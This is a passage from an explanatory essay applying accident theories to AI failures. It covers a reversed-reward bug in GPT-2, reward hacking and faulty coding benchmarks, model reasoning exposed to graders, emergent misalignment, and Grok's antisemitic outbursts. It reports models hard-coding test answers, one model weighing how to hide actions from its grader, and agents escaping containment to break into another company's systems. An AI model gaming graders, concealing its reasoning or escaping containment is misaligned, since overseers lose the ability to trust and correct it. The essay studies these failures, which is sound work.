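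These organisations seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by changing who made decisions. In routine work people followed the ordinary hierarchy, but in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem decided, whatever their rank. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that this is possible because people make decisions locally but share the same goals and culture. The psychologist Karl Weick listed other habits, including constant training, often in simulators, because such organisations can learn little by trial and error. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe also described a "preoccupation with failure", in which staff report small anomalies promptly and treat them as signs of a wider problem.

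Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever gone off by accident and no false alarm had started a war, but he found many near misses in the archives and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. In a 1979 false alert, which *Machine Failing* retells, data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same time as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The United States took the first steps towards retaliation before anyone established that there was no attack.

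La Porte objected that Sagan had made a straw man of his group's work, because the group had never promised that good organisation would guarantee safety. Near misses are also ambiguous evidence. In the 1979 alert, the system produced a dangerous coincidence nobody had foreseen, as Perrow would expect, but people caught the error in time, as La Porte and his colleagues would expect of a reliable organisation.

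Calling an accident "inevitable" does not show how likely it is within a system's lifetime. If a system has the same small chance of an accident every year, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty over time, however small the yearly figure. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 gives about a 33 per cent chance of an accident within 40 years, while 1 in 10,000 gives about 0.4 per cent. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, but only the first should worry the operators of a plant that will close after 40 years. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who made this objection when they tried to reconcile the two theories.

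Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, complained in 1999 that Perrow had defined complexity and coupling too loosely for anyone to test the theory. Without a way to measure them, an analyst can classify a system as complex and tightly coupled after it has had an accident. Hopkins later argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because ordinary management failures, especially in passing on information, were enough to explain it. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

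### Safety as a control problem

In Perrow's theory, accidents start with small failures that combine. Leveson wanted a theory that also covered accidents in which nothing breaks, as probably happened on the Mars Polar Lander. Her theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and uses feedback from sensors or reports to update its model of the process's state. At Three Mile Island the feedback was wrong, so the operators acted on a false model of the reactor.

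In Leveson's scheme a control action can be unsafe in four ways, and earlier accidents provide an example of each:

- The controller does not give an action that safety requires. Uber's car did not brake for the pedestrian.
- The controller gives an action that creates a danger. The Therac-25 fired its strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.
- The controller gives an action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The Mars Polar Lander probably shut down its engines about 40 metres above the ground.
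- The controller stops an action too soon or continues it for too long. Knight Capital's router went on sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders.

The same loop describes managers who control engineers and regulators who control companies, so a STAMP analysis can use the same terms for a line of code and a government agency.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a paper that sets out this systems approach, accepts that Perrow recognised the difficulties but calls him too pessimistic about dealing with them. Engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Leveson and colleagues have pointed out that air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which leaves time and room to correct a mistake. If they are right, air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's best examples, was loosely coupled by design,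 and its good record is little evidence that culture can make a tightly coupled system safe.

STAMP is also vulnerable to hindsight, because an investigator who knows how an accident ended can nearly always name a control that would have prevented it. The model does not estimate how likely an accident is. Its value depends on whether engineers can find the missing controls before an accident, which is the purpose of STPA, a hazard analysis method based on the same control loop.

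*Machine Failing* criticises the two older theories for starting with how military organisations operate their systems, when designers and contractors make many of the decisions that affect safety years earlier. The article cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of such decisions fall in the concept stage. In the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software gradually lost tracking precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the bug and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long.

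The article argues that this was not a normal accident, because people understood its cause, and that a better culture in the army would not have prevented it. The second point is less convincing if "culture" includes the contractor's culture. In Leveson's terms, the developers lacked feedback about how soldiers used the system.

### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

A system can also become more dangerous without a change to its design. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described in 1997 how ordinary work moves towards the boundary of safe operation. Managers try to avoid economic failure and staff try to avoid an unbearable workload, and both pressures push the work towards that boundary. Each shortcut makes sense to the person who takes it. In a system with many safeguards, ignoring one usually has no visible effect, so nobody can see how close the boundary is.

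Williams and Yampolskiy use a similar idea to explain how both of the older theories could be right at different times. A reliable organisation resists drift for a while, but then its practice slowly departs from the written procedures. This loosens the coupling between its parts, because people stop relying on each other to follow the rules. If an emergency then requires close coordination, people are no longer prepared, and a normal accident may follow.

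The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, took this as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the burden of proof had reversed, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. *Challenger* broke apart after 73 seconds and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan concluded that the managers believed the launch was safe and had not knowingly gambled with lives.

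Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the research on such disasters. Two of them, schedule pressure and false assurance from earlier success, are clear in the *Challenger* case. The third is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps information from the people who could act on it. They see this at Three Mile Island, where operators had handled minor anomalies informally for years without reporting them. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, and their example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

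Boeing developed the 737 MAX after its rival Airbus announced the A320neo. Modifying the existing 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and if regulators accepted the MAX as a variant of the 737, airlines could avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the aircraft was pitched steeply upward. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations. Someone assessed each change and found it acceptable, including Boeing's later decisions to give MCAS more control over the aircraft and to make it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

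In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots could not overcome it, and 346 people died. MCAS responded to the false readings as Boeing had designed it to. In Leveson's terms, a controller took an unsafe action because its feedback was false.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that Boeing had cited the system's success on a military tanker as evidence to regulators, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. The Ariane 5 engineers had also trusted software because it worked on another vehicle. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which should have checked Boeing's reasoning, had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. A congressional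 investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

These cases show how drift can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit, having chosen the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar behaviour in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. If the behaviour is that common, most organisations that normalise some deviance presumably do not have a catastrophe, and the theory does not predict which ones will.

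### Where AI fits on Perrow's chart

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than reactors or aircraft. Nobody can fully trace how a neural network reaches its output or test how it will respond to every situation. After a failure, it may be unclear whether the cause was a sensor, the training data or an attack. Some AI systems also act too fast for a human supervisor to stop them in time, especially in financial markets and on battlefields. Like Perrow, Maas worried about safeguards, because monitoring software can fail unnoticed and operators may come to trust a system so much that they approve whatever it recommends. His example was the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. *Machine Failing* uses the same incidents as evidence that the problems began during development.

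In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues placed AI differently on the same chart. They considered AI systems complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few of them passed one model's output to another. The two papers applied the same theory but disagreed about coupling, one of its two dimensions, which supports Hopkins's complaint that its terms are vague.

The disagreement shrinks if coupling depends on how people use a model. Maas made an exception for algorithms that advise on prison sentences, because courts act slowly enough to notice errors. Bianchi and colleagues proposed that a car controlled through a language model should ask for confirmation before it performs an operation, which would loosen the coupling. But Maas's point about trust applies here too, since a driver who has approved a hundred harmless requests may stop reading them. The same model can be loosely coupled when a person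 reads its answers and tightly coupled when it runs commands as an agent without waiting. Such agents have become much more common since 2023, so Bianchi and colleagues' placement of language models is out of date.

They also proposed two properties that Perrow's chart lacks, availability and incompleteness. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain an AI model, whereas few organisations can build a reactor, so an accident can start in many more places. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may do worse on inputs unlike its training data.

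Williams and Yampolskiy looked for properties of the whole system that make accidents more likely, instead of a single root cause. They support tools that explain a model's errors but warn that these tools also add complexity. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators. A tool that reports only that something is wrong may do less damage than one that gives a false explanation.

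### Reliable organisations and drift in AI companies

It is uncertain whether AI developers could copy the organisations the Berkeley group studied. Those organisations learn from near misses, and Maas doubts that operators would always recognise a near miss in an opaque system. Kroll and colleagues are more hopeful because large technology companies already keep complicated services running with a practice called site reliability engineering. Its main tool is an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail, and managers are expected to delay new features once the service exceeds it. But this works partly because downtime costs the company money. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think outside pressure such as regulation has to replace that incentive.

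Barkett and colleagues claim that all four of their mechanisms are present in the companies building the most advanced AI. These companies compete to release models, treat a model's test results and a release without incident as evidence that it is safe, and separate safety researchers from the managers who decide on releases. They also largely set and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing did its own certification work. Kroll and colleagues describe similar pressures and call them "unlearned lessons".

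The evidence is weaker for drift itself than for the conditions that might produce it. Barkett and colleagues admit that revised safety policies and the departure of safety researchers are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that the containment failed, but demonstrating normalised deviance would also require evidence that staff had become used to smaller escapes.

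Barkett and colleagues propose a test that compares successive versions of company safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the changes should make the rules more permissive over time and follow moves by competitors. As far as Barkett and colleagues know, nobody has yet published the result of such a test.

### When a part is learned

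The theories work best when someone can say what each part is supposed to do. A relief valve should close on command, and an investigator can check whether it did. A trained model has no comparable description, so people judge it in other ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether it worked.

One way is to ask whether the model does what its developers trained it to do. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on health care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model badly underestimated their needs, though it may have predicted costs well. This happened even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

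Another way is to set a minimum score. Suppose a buyer requires a model to classify 95 per cent of test images correctly, and it classifies 96 per cent correctly. The model meets the requirement but gets 4 per cent of the images wrong, and the requirement does not specify which ones it may get wrong. If such an error causes a crash, an investigator could call it a component failure because the answer was wrong, or an interaction failure because the model met its requirement and the rest of the system could not tolerate the error. The label for the Mars Polar Lander failure depended on which document the investigator treated as the specification, but for a learned model there may be no document that settles the question.

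This difficulty is older than modern AI. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. A controller could work smoothly for a long time, then oscillate violently and recover by itself. During the calm period, its input varied too little for it to estimate its settings correctly, so they drifted. The oscillation varied the input enough for the controller to correct its settings. The designers could not predict this because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment.

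Kroll and colleagues use similar cases from ordinary hardware and software to argue that surprising behaviour does not make AI an exception to safety science. Their argument is persuasive for the organisations around a model. They also warn against treating a large model as one simple component, because it combines a vast number of inputs and human choices that used to be separate. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of machine translation, which once passed each sentence through several steps with a check after each one. A single neural network now does all the steps, so there are fewer interfaces where modules can be incompatible, but also fewer places to catch an error.

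Leveson's approach handles this better than the others because engineers can set a limit for the whole system without fully describing the model. They can require, for example, that an agent never delete a customer's records without approval, and enforce the rule outside the model. The controller's model of the process is harder to examine. An engineer can read the variable in which the Mars Polar Lander's software stored a false touchdown, but a neural network spreads what it has learned about its surroundings over millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably read it.

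## Errors in training code, rewards and data

The programs that train a model are ordinary software and contain ordinary bugs. Some crash or waste the training run, while others change what the model learns without disrupting the run.

### How training turns a score into behaviour

Developers often finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran this loop on two million outputs in each main experiment. The loop increases whatever reward the code computes, whether or not it matches what the developers wanted.

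An agent can learn the wrong behavior from a correct score if its training examples are too uniform. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which trainers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

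Training tolerates random labelling mistakes better than bugs in the code that computes the reward. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. Paid labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Two labellers picked the same continuation only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Yet after 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88 per cent of comparisons. Random mistakes by labellers partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but errors from a bug in the reward code don't, because the bug produces the same error every time.

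### The reversed reward at OpenAI

The same project produced the GPT-2 bug in which a reversed sign made the model write offensive text. To see why one sign had this effect, it helps to look at what the program was supposed to maximise, which was the average of

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term penalizes texts that the model in training produces much more often than the original did, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The average of the log-ratio over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

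The labellers judged only the style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. Without the penalty, a model trained to sound positive wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

The best possible model for this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, R must be the same for every text, because otherwise the model could raise the average by moving a little probability from a text with a lower R to one with a higher R. Setting R equal to a constant and solving for π gives

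π ∝ ρ · exp(r/β)

Ideal training multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more influence.

Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the model can write only three texts. The percentages below are rounded.

| Text | Original probability | Reward | After training, correct sign | After training, reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
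| Cheerful | 60% | +1 | 92% | 2% |
| Neutral | 39% | 0 | 8% | 9% |
| Obscene | 1% | −3 | almost 0% | 90% |

Reversing the reward multiplies the obscene text's original probability by exp(6), about 400, and the cheerful text's by about one seventh. A text that the original model wrote 1% of the time now appears 90% of the time, and it is still fluent because the original model could have written it.

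Ziegler and colleagues' description of the bug is a little confusing on this point. They expected a reversed reward on its own to lead to gibberish, but the bug "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". If both terms in the formula for R are reversed, the trained model scores higher by moving away from the original model, so it should produce gibberish. A fourth text in the example could be a meaningless string with a reward of 0 and an original probability of 10⁻²⁰. With both terms reversed, a model that always wrote the obscene text would score about 5.3, and one that always wrote the meaningless string would score about 23.

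But Ziegler and colleagues got fluent text and say the model was "still regularizing towards natural language", so the penalty must have kept its proper effect. Most likely, the first flip applied to the whole of R, including the penalty, and the second flip restored the penalty's correct sign. The program would then have maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), as in the last column of the table. This is a reconstruction, because they do not print the faulty lines.

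The labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative and never choose them, however cheerful they were, so the reward model learned to give such text very low scores. Once the sign changed, those became the highest scores available, and the language model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

Someone introduced the bug while reorganising existing code, and it lasted for an entire training run. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and do not say how many hours it took. Even if they had been awake, they might not have noticed the bug from a graph of the reward, because a program that computes the reward with the wrong sign can also plot it with the wrong sign, so that the line rises as expected.

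The researchers suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that was going wrong, with something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the assembly line stop production. This would work only if labellers saw what the model was writing at the time. In some of OpenAI's experiments, the researchers kept sending labellers fresh text during training, usually with a delay of about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). In others, labellers rated only the original model's text, before training began, so a cord would not have helped.

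### Reversed objectives in more capable systems

Bugs like this one have prompted a worry that, in much more powerful systems, a reversed objective could be worse than a random one. A random objective would probably have nothing to do with people. A very capable system pursuing it might still do enormous damage, for instance by using up resources that people need, but the suffering would be a side effect. An objective that accurately describes what people value also contains detailed information about what harms them, because it gives harmful outcomes low scores. Reversing the sign keeps that information but makes the system seek the lowest-scoring outcomes. If this is right, the danger grows as developers describe human values more accurately, because reversing a more accurate description produces a worse objective.

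In a small example, a reversed reward led GPT-2 to produce what Ziegler and colleagues called "maximally bad output", judged by the standard they had taught it. A meaningless reward would have produced meaningless or bland text.

A reversed reward normally ruins a system's abilities along with its values. If a company reversed the whole reward for a model that was learning to program, the model would learn to write programs that fail, and it would not become very capable of anything. The argument therefore applies only to bugs that reverse the values and leave the competence intact. Something like this happened to GPT-2, which had learned to write before the reinforcement learning began, so the penalty only had to preserve the skill. Today's models also acquire much of their ability in earlier stages of training, so the argument can still apply to them.

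A reversed model would also be easy to notice. Anyone who had read a page of GPT-2's output during the run would have stopped it. Such obvious output is good protection as long as somebody looks at it before the system can affect anything important. The protection is weaker if the reversal comes later, in an update to a system that people already trust, or if the system can tell when someone is testing it.

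It is also doubtful that the outputs a learned reward model scores lowest are the opposite of what people value. OpenAI's reward model learned from choices between ordinary continuations, so its training data contained little evidence about extremes, and the lowest-scoring text could easily have been odd and harmless. The instruction about sexual content removed that uncertainty by marking one kind of text as especially bad. A developer who gives a reward model many detailed examples of terrible behaviour, to steer the system away from it, also teaches the model what to score lowest.

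Modern training uses many separate tasks and graders, so a single sign error would usually affect only some of them. This makes a complete reversal less likely, though a partial one could be harder to notice. It is reasonable to think the outcome would be terrible, but the argument gives little reason to think it probable.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

A grader can also mislead training when the reward has the correct sign. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and forum posts, using 60,000 choices by labellers. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98 per cent of the time for news articles and 71 per cent of the time for forum posts. Labellers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84 per cent of comparisons for news and 96 per cent for forum posts, but the researchers thought the human summaries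 conveyed the content better.

The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, and OpenAI suspected that labellers who wanted to work fast chose summaries that copied. The outcome was fairly mild, since a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of one and 26 of the other were accurate. The training had worked as designed and produced what the labellers rewarded, so no test of the code would have revealed a problem.

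For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's audits of two well-known benchmarks suggest that such tests are often wrong, even though they look more objective. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what models can do. Both of these benchmarks use tasks from real software projects. A model changes the project's code, and the tests check whether the change is correct.

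OpenAI released the earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 to try to repair faults in an older set. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it abandoned the repaired version too, because models had increasingly been exposed to its problems in training. The news site The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reported that OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark and were the most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the rest, but at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark was faulty.

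OpenAI recommended that researchers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the broken tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. A separate audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names used by the project's programmers, which a model could only have guessed or memorised. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because it found that some models copied the solution from the project's recorded history.

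Faults in these benchmarks mislead people about a model without changing the model itself. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which can matter for safety because OpenAI uses such measurements when deciding how to deploy its models.

In training, the same faults would instead affect what the model learns. Suppose a test requires a class name that the instructions never mention. An honest solution scores nothing, however good it is. If the model never passes, it learns nothing useful from the task. But if it once passes by finding the expected answers in a test file, training will make that trick more common, because nothing else it does on the task earns a reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

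The audits do not show how many faulty tests end up in training, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported on faults in its own training environments (the tasks and their graders). It checked these environments before training Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the check found many faults, including opportunities for reward hacking, and that staff fixed them. The check did not catch every faulty environment in time, and the company has not measured what share it catches.

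### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check this text for signs that a model plans to cheat, but it is informative only if training has not penalised the model for revealing such plans. If a grader sees a plan to cheat and lowers the score, the model can regain the lost reward either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. Developers who want to rely on the reasoning therefore try to hide it from the graders.

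*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compiles Anthropic's disclosures of cases where the reward code had access to a model's reasoning during training. According to the post, a technical error gave the code this access in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of its training. The reasoning of Opus 4, an even earlier model, was also exposed, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

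The post suggests a simple check that could have found the larger error, which is to read 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8 per cent of episodes were affected, the chance that all 100 samples would be clean is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would probably have been missed, because at a rate of 0.01 per cent, 100 samples have only about a 1 per cent chance of including a case. The reader would also have to know that the graders should not receive reasoning. The post's explanation, labelled as speculation, is that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. If so, the cause resembles the poor communication between teams that Lutz found behind interface faults in spacecraft software.

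It is uncertain whether the exposure changed the models. One commenter on the post noted that the 8 per cent came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The commenter argued that the grader for such work checks only whether the model completed the task, so the reasoning should not have affected the score. Someone replied that it quite likely did, since a grader shown a stated intention to cheat would naturally give a lower score. Neither cites the graders' instructions, which would help to settle the matter. One contributor to the post also doubts that these accidents were the main influence on how Anthropic's models reason in text. In this contributor's view, the models do not separate reasoning sharply from answers, so any training on the answers shapes the reasoning too.

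Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges that the incident could have affected how the model uses its reasoning. It also describes a few training episodes in which researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it was considering how a grader would score its work, which its written reasoning did not mention. In one episode, the model considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. These episodes are evidence that the written reasoning was sometimes incomplete, but they don't show that the bug was the cause, because a model might develop the same habit without it.

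Anthropic judged that the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not create significant safety risks with this model, but conceded that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. The concession seems more important, because this bug damaged a means of detecting other problems. A company that finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning will feel reassured, even if the model has learned to leave things out.

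### From a flawed score to misalignment

In the simplest case, a deployed model repeats behavior that a faulty grader rewarded in training. Anthropic calls this direct misalignment and gives the example of hard-coding, in which a model writes a program that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem. A model that learned to do this in training may do it again on a customer's code, leaving the customer with software that passes its tests but does not work.

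A narrow fault in training can also cause harmful behaviour that nobody trained. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which is summarised in a later study that builds on it, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues took language models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) on examples of an assistant answering with code that contained security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

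Models trained on a comparison dataset of secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational did not change either, which suggests that the vulnerabilities alone were not the cause. The two insecure datasets differed in the code's apparent purpose. An assistant is being helpful when it gives flawed code to a student who asked for an example, but careless or hostile when it gives that code to an unsuspecting user. One explanation is that the models learned to act like a careless or hostile assistant in general.

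Betley and colleagues built their dataset of insecure code deliberately. A company that let such code into its training data by accident would probably have it mixed with a lot of sound code, and the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of a small share. But insecure code is easy to find, because programmers often publish it without knowing it is vulnerable.

In November 2025 Anthropic published research on a similar effect in which the narrow fault was reward hacking. This is closer to a real accident, since faulty graders are a normal part of training and don't have to be planted. Anthropic wrote in its later risk report that, in experiments of this type, its researchers had produced misaligned models when they tried to, but small changes to its ordinary training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic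 was much less confident that the result would hold for Mythos Preview, which is far more capable.

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting as a backup against this kind of spread. Developers word the training instructions so that a behaviour they have failed to remove appears permitted, hoping that the model will not learn from it to misbehave in other situations. The educational framing in Betley and colleagues' experiment seems to have worked similarly.

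Training data can teach a model the wrong behavior even when no single example is wrong. A company that wants a model to refuse dangerous requests needs the right balance between examples of refusing and examples of helping, and a surplus of either may teach the model to refuse too much or too little. Anthropic calls this proxy misalignment. Reviewing the examples one at a time would not reveal the problem, just as a reviewer could have approved the Ariane software against its own specification. Anthropic considers this form harder to detect during training than the direct kind, but expects it to be less severe because it sees no reason why accidental imbalances should give a model a consistent hidden aim.

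In all these cases, a software bug led to misalignment as part of the same accident. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind classify such cases as misalignment, which is reasonable for deciding how to contain the finished model, but an ordinary code review may be the easiest way to prevent the accident.

Correcting a faulty grader fixes the next training run, but a model that has already learned from it keeps the behaviour until its developers retrain it or return to an earlier copy. Later models can also inherit the behaviour, because developers sometimes use reasoning written by one model to start training the next. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* warns that a later model could pick up a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning, even if its own training code has no such bug.

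## Errors in the software that runs and instructs a model

A finished model does nothing until other software sends it text and turns its output into a reply. Faults in this software can change the reply even when training went well and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. A typical request to a chatbot goes through seven stages:

1. The software puts the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the user's message.
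2. It adds other text the model may need, such as earlier messages or search results.
3. A router picks a server to handle the request.
4. The server uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
5. A sampling program chooses one token. The server repeats the last two steps until the reply is complete.
6. Filters remove material that the user or the model should not receive. Some of them work on the text going in.
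7. A network delivers the reply.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how Grok tagged an unrelated account, remarked on the surname "Steinberg" and, when users asked about the remark, replied with many stereotypes about Jews. Members of both houses of Congress complained in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour.

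xAI apologised a few days later and published an explanation, much of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had unintentionally added a set of old instructions to its prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok on X. The company said that the language model itself was not the cause and that its other services had behaved normally.

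xAI removed instructions, tested the result, and identified three lines that it held responsible. One instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the hate speech in a thread when it should have refused to join in. An update that reactivated old code had also caused large trading losses at Knight Capital.

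There are good reasons to believe that changing a system prompt can alter an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, says so in Fortune (2025), and The New York Times found the same when it put questions to Grok under different prompts. The Decoder reports that Grok had been saying right-wing political violence was more frequent, but associated the left with more violent incidents after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect". Fortune also notes that a prompt from two months earlier had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The instructions that xAI says returned by accident include a nearly identical warning, which fits its claim that they were old.

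The Forward reports that Grok blamed "Jewish executives" for "forced diversity" in Hollywood on Sunday 6 July, the day before the faulty update, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's explanation. That weekend xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. The company removed this instruction on the Tuesday, according to NPR, so somebody there apparently suspected it, but the published explanation does not mention it. In May, xAI had also blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa and engaged in Holocaust denial. The members of Congress saw a pattern and asked what had happened to the checks xAI promised in May.

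The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse, partly because the corrected prompt again encouraged politically incorrect claims. But that detail also supports xAI's account, because if Grok could run with such an instruction without praising Hitler, the deliberate line was probably not enough to cause the outbreak by itself. Before xAI published its explanation, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested a different cause. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she says X was probably already running an early version of Grok 4, which would need retraining. That cause is less likely if deleting a few lines solved the problem, although only xAI ran the tests and it gave no figures.

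The old instructions probably turned a bad tendency into the outbreak of 8 July, but they can't explain the post from the Sunday before. xAI had chosen to make Grok more provocative, and the bug pushed it further in that direction. The model also had to be capable of writing such things. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thinks its training and the material it draws on likely played a role. The update can be called an accident, but the choice to encourage provocation was arguably reckless.

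### Search results and lost reasoning

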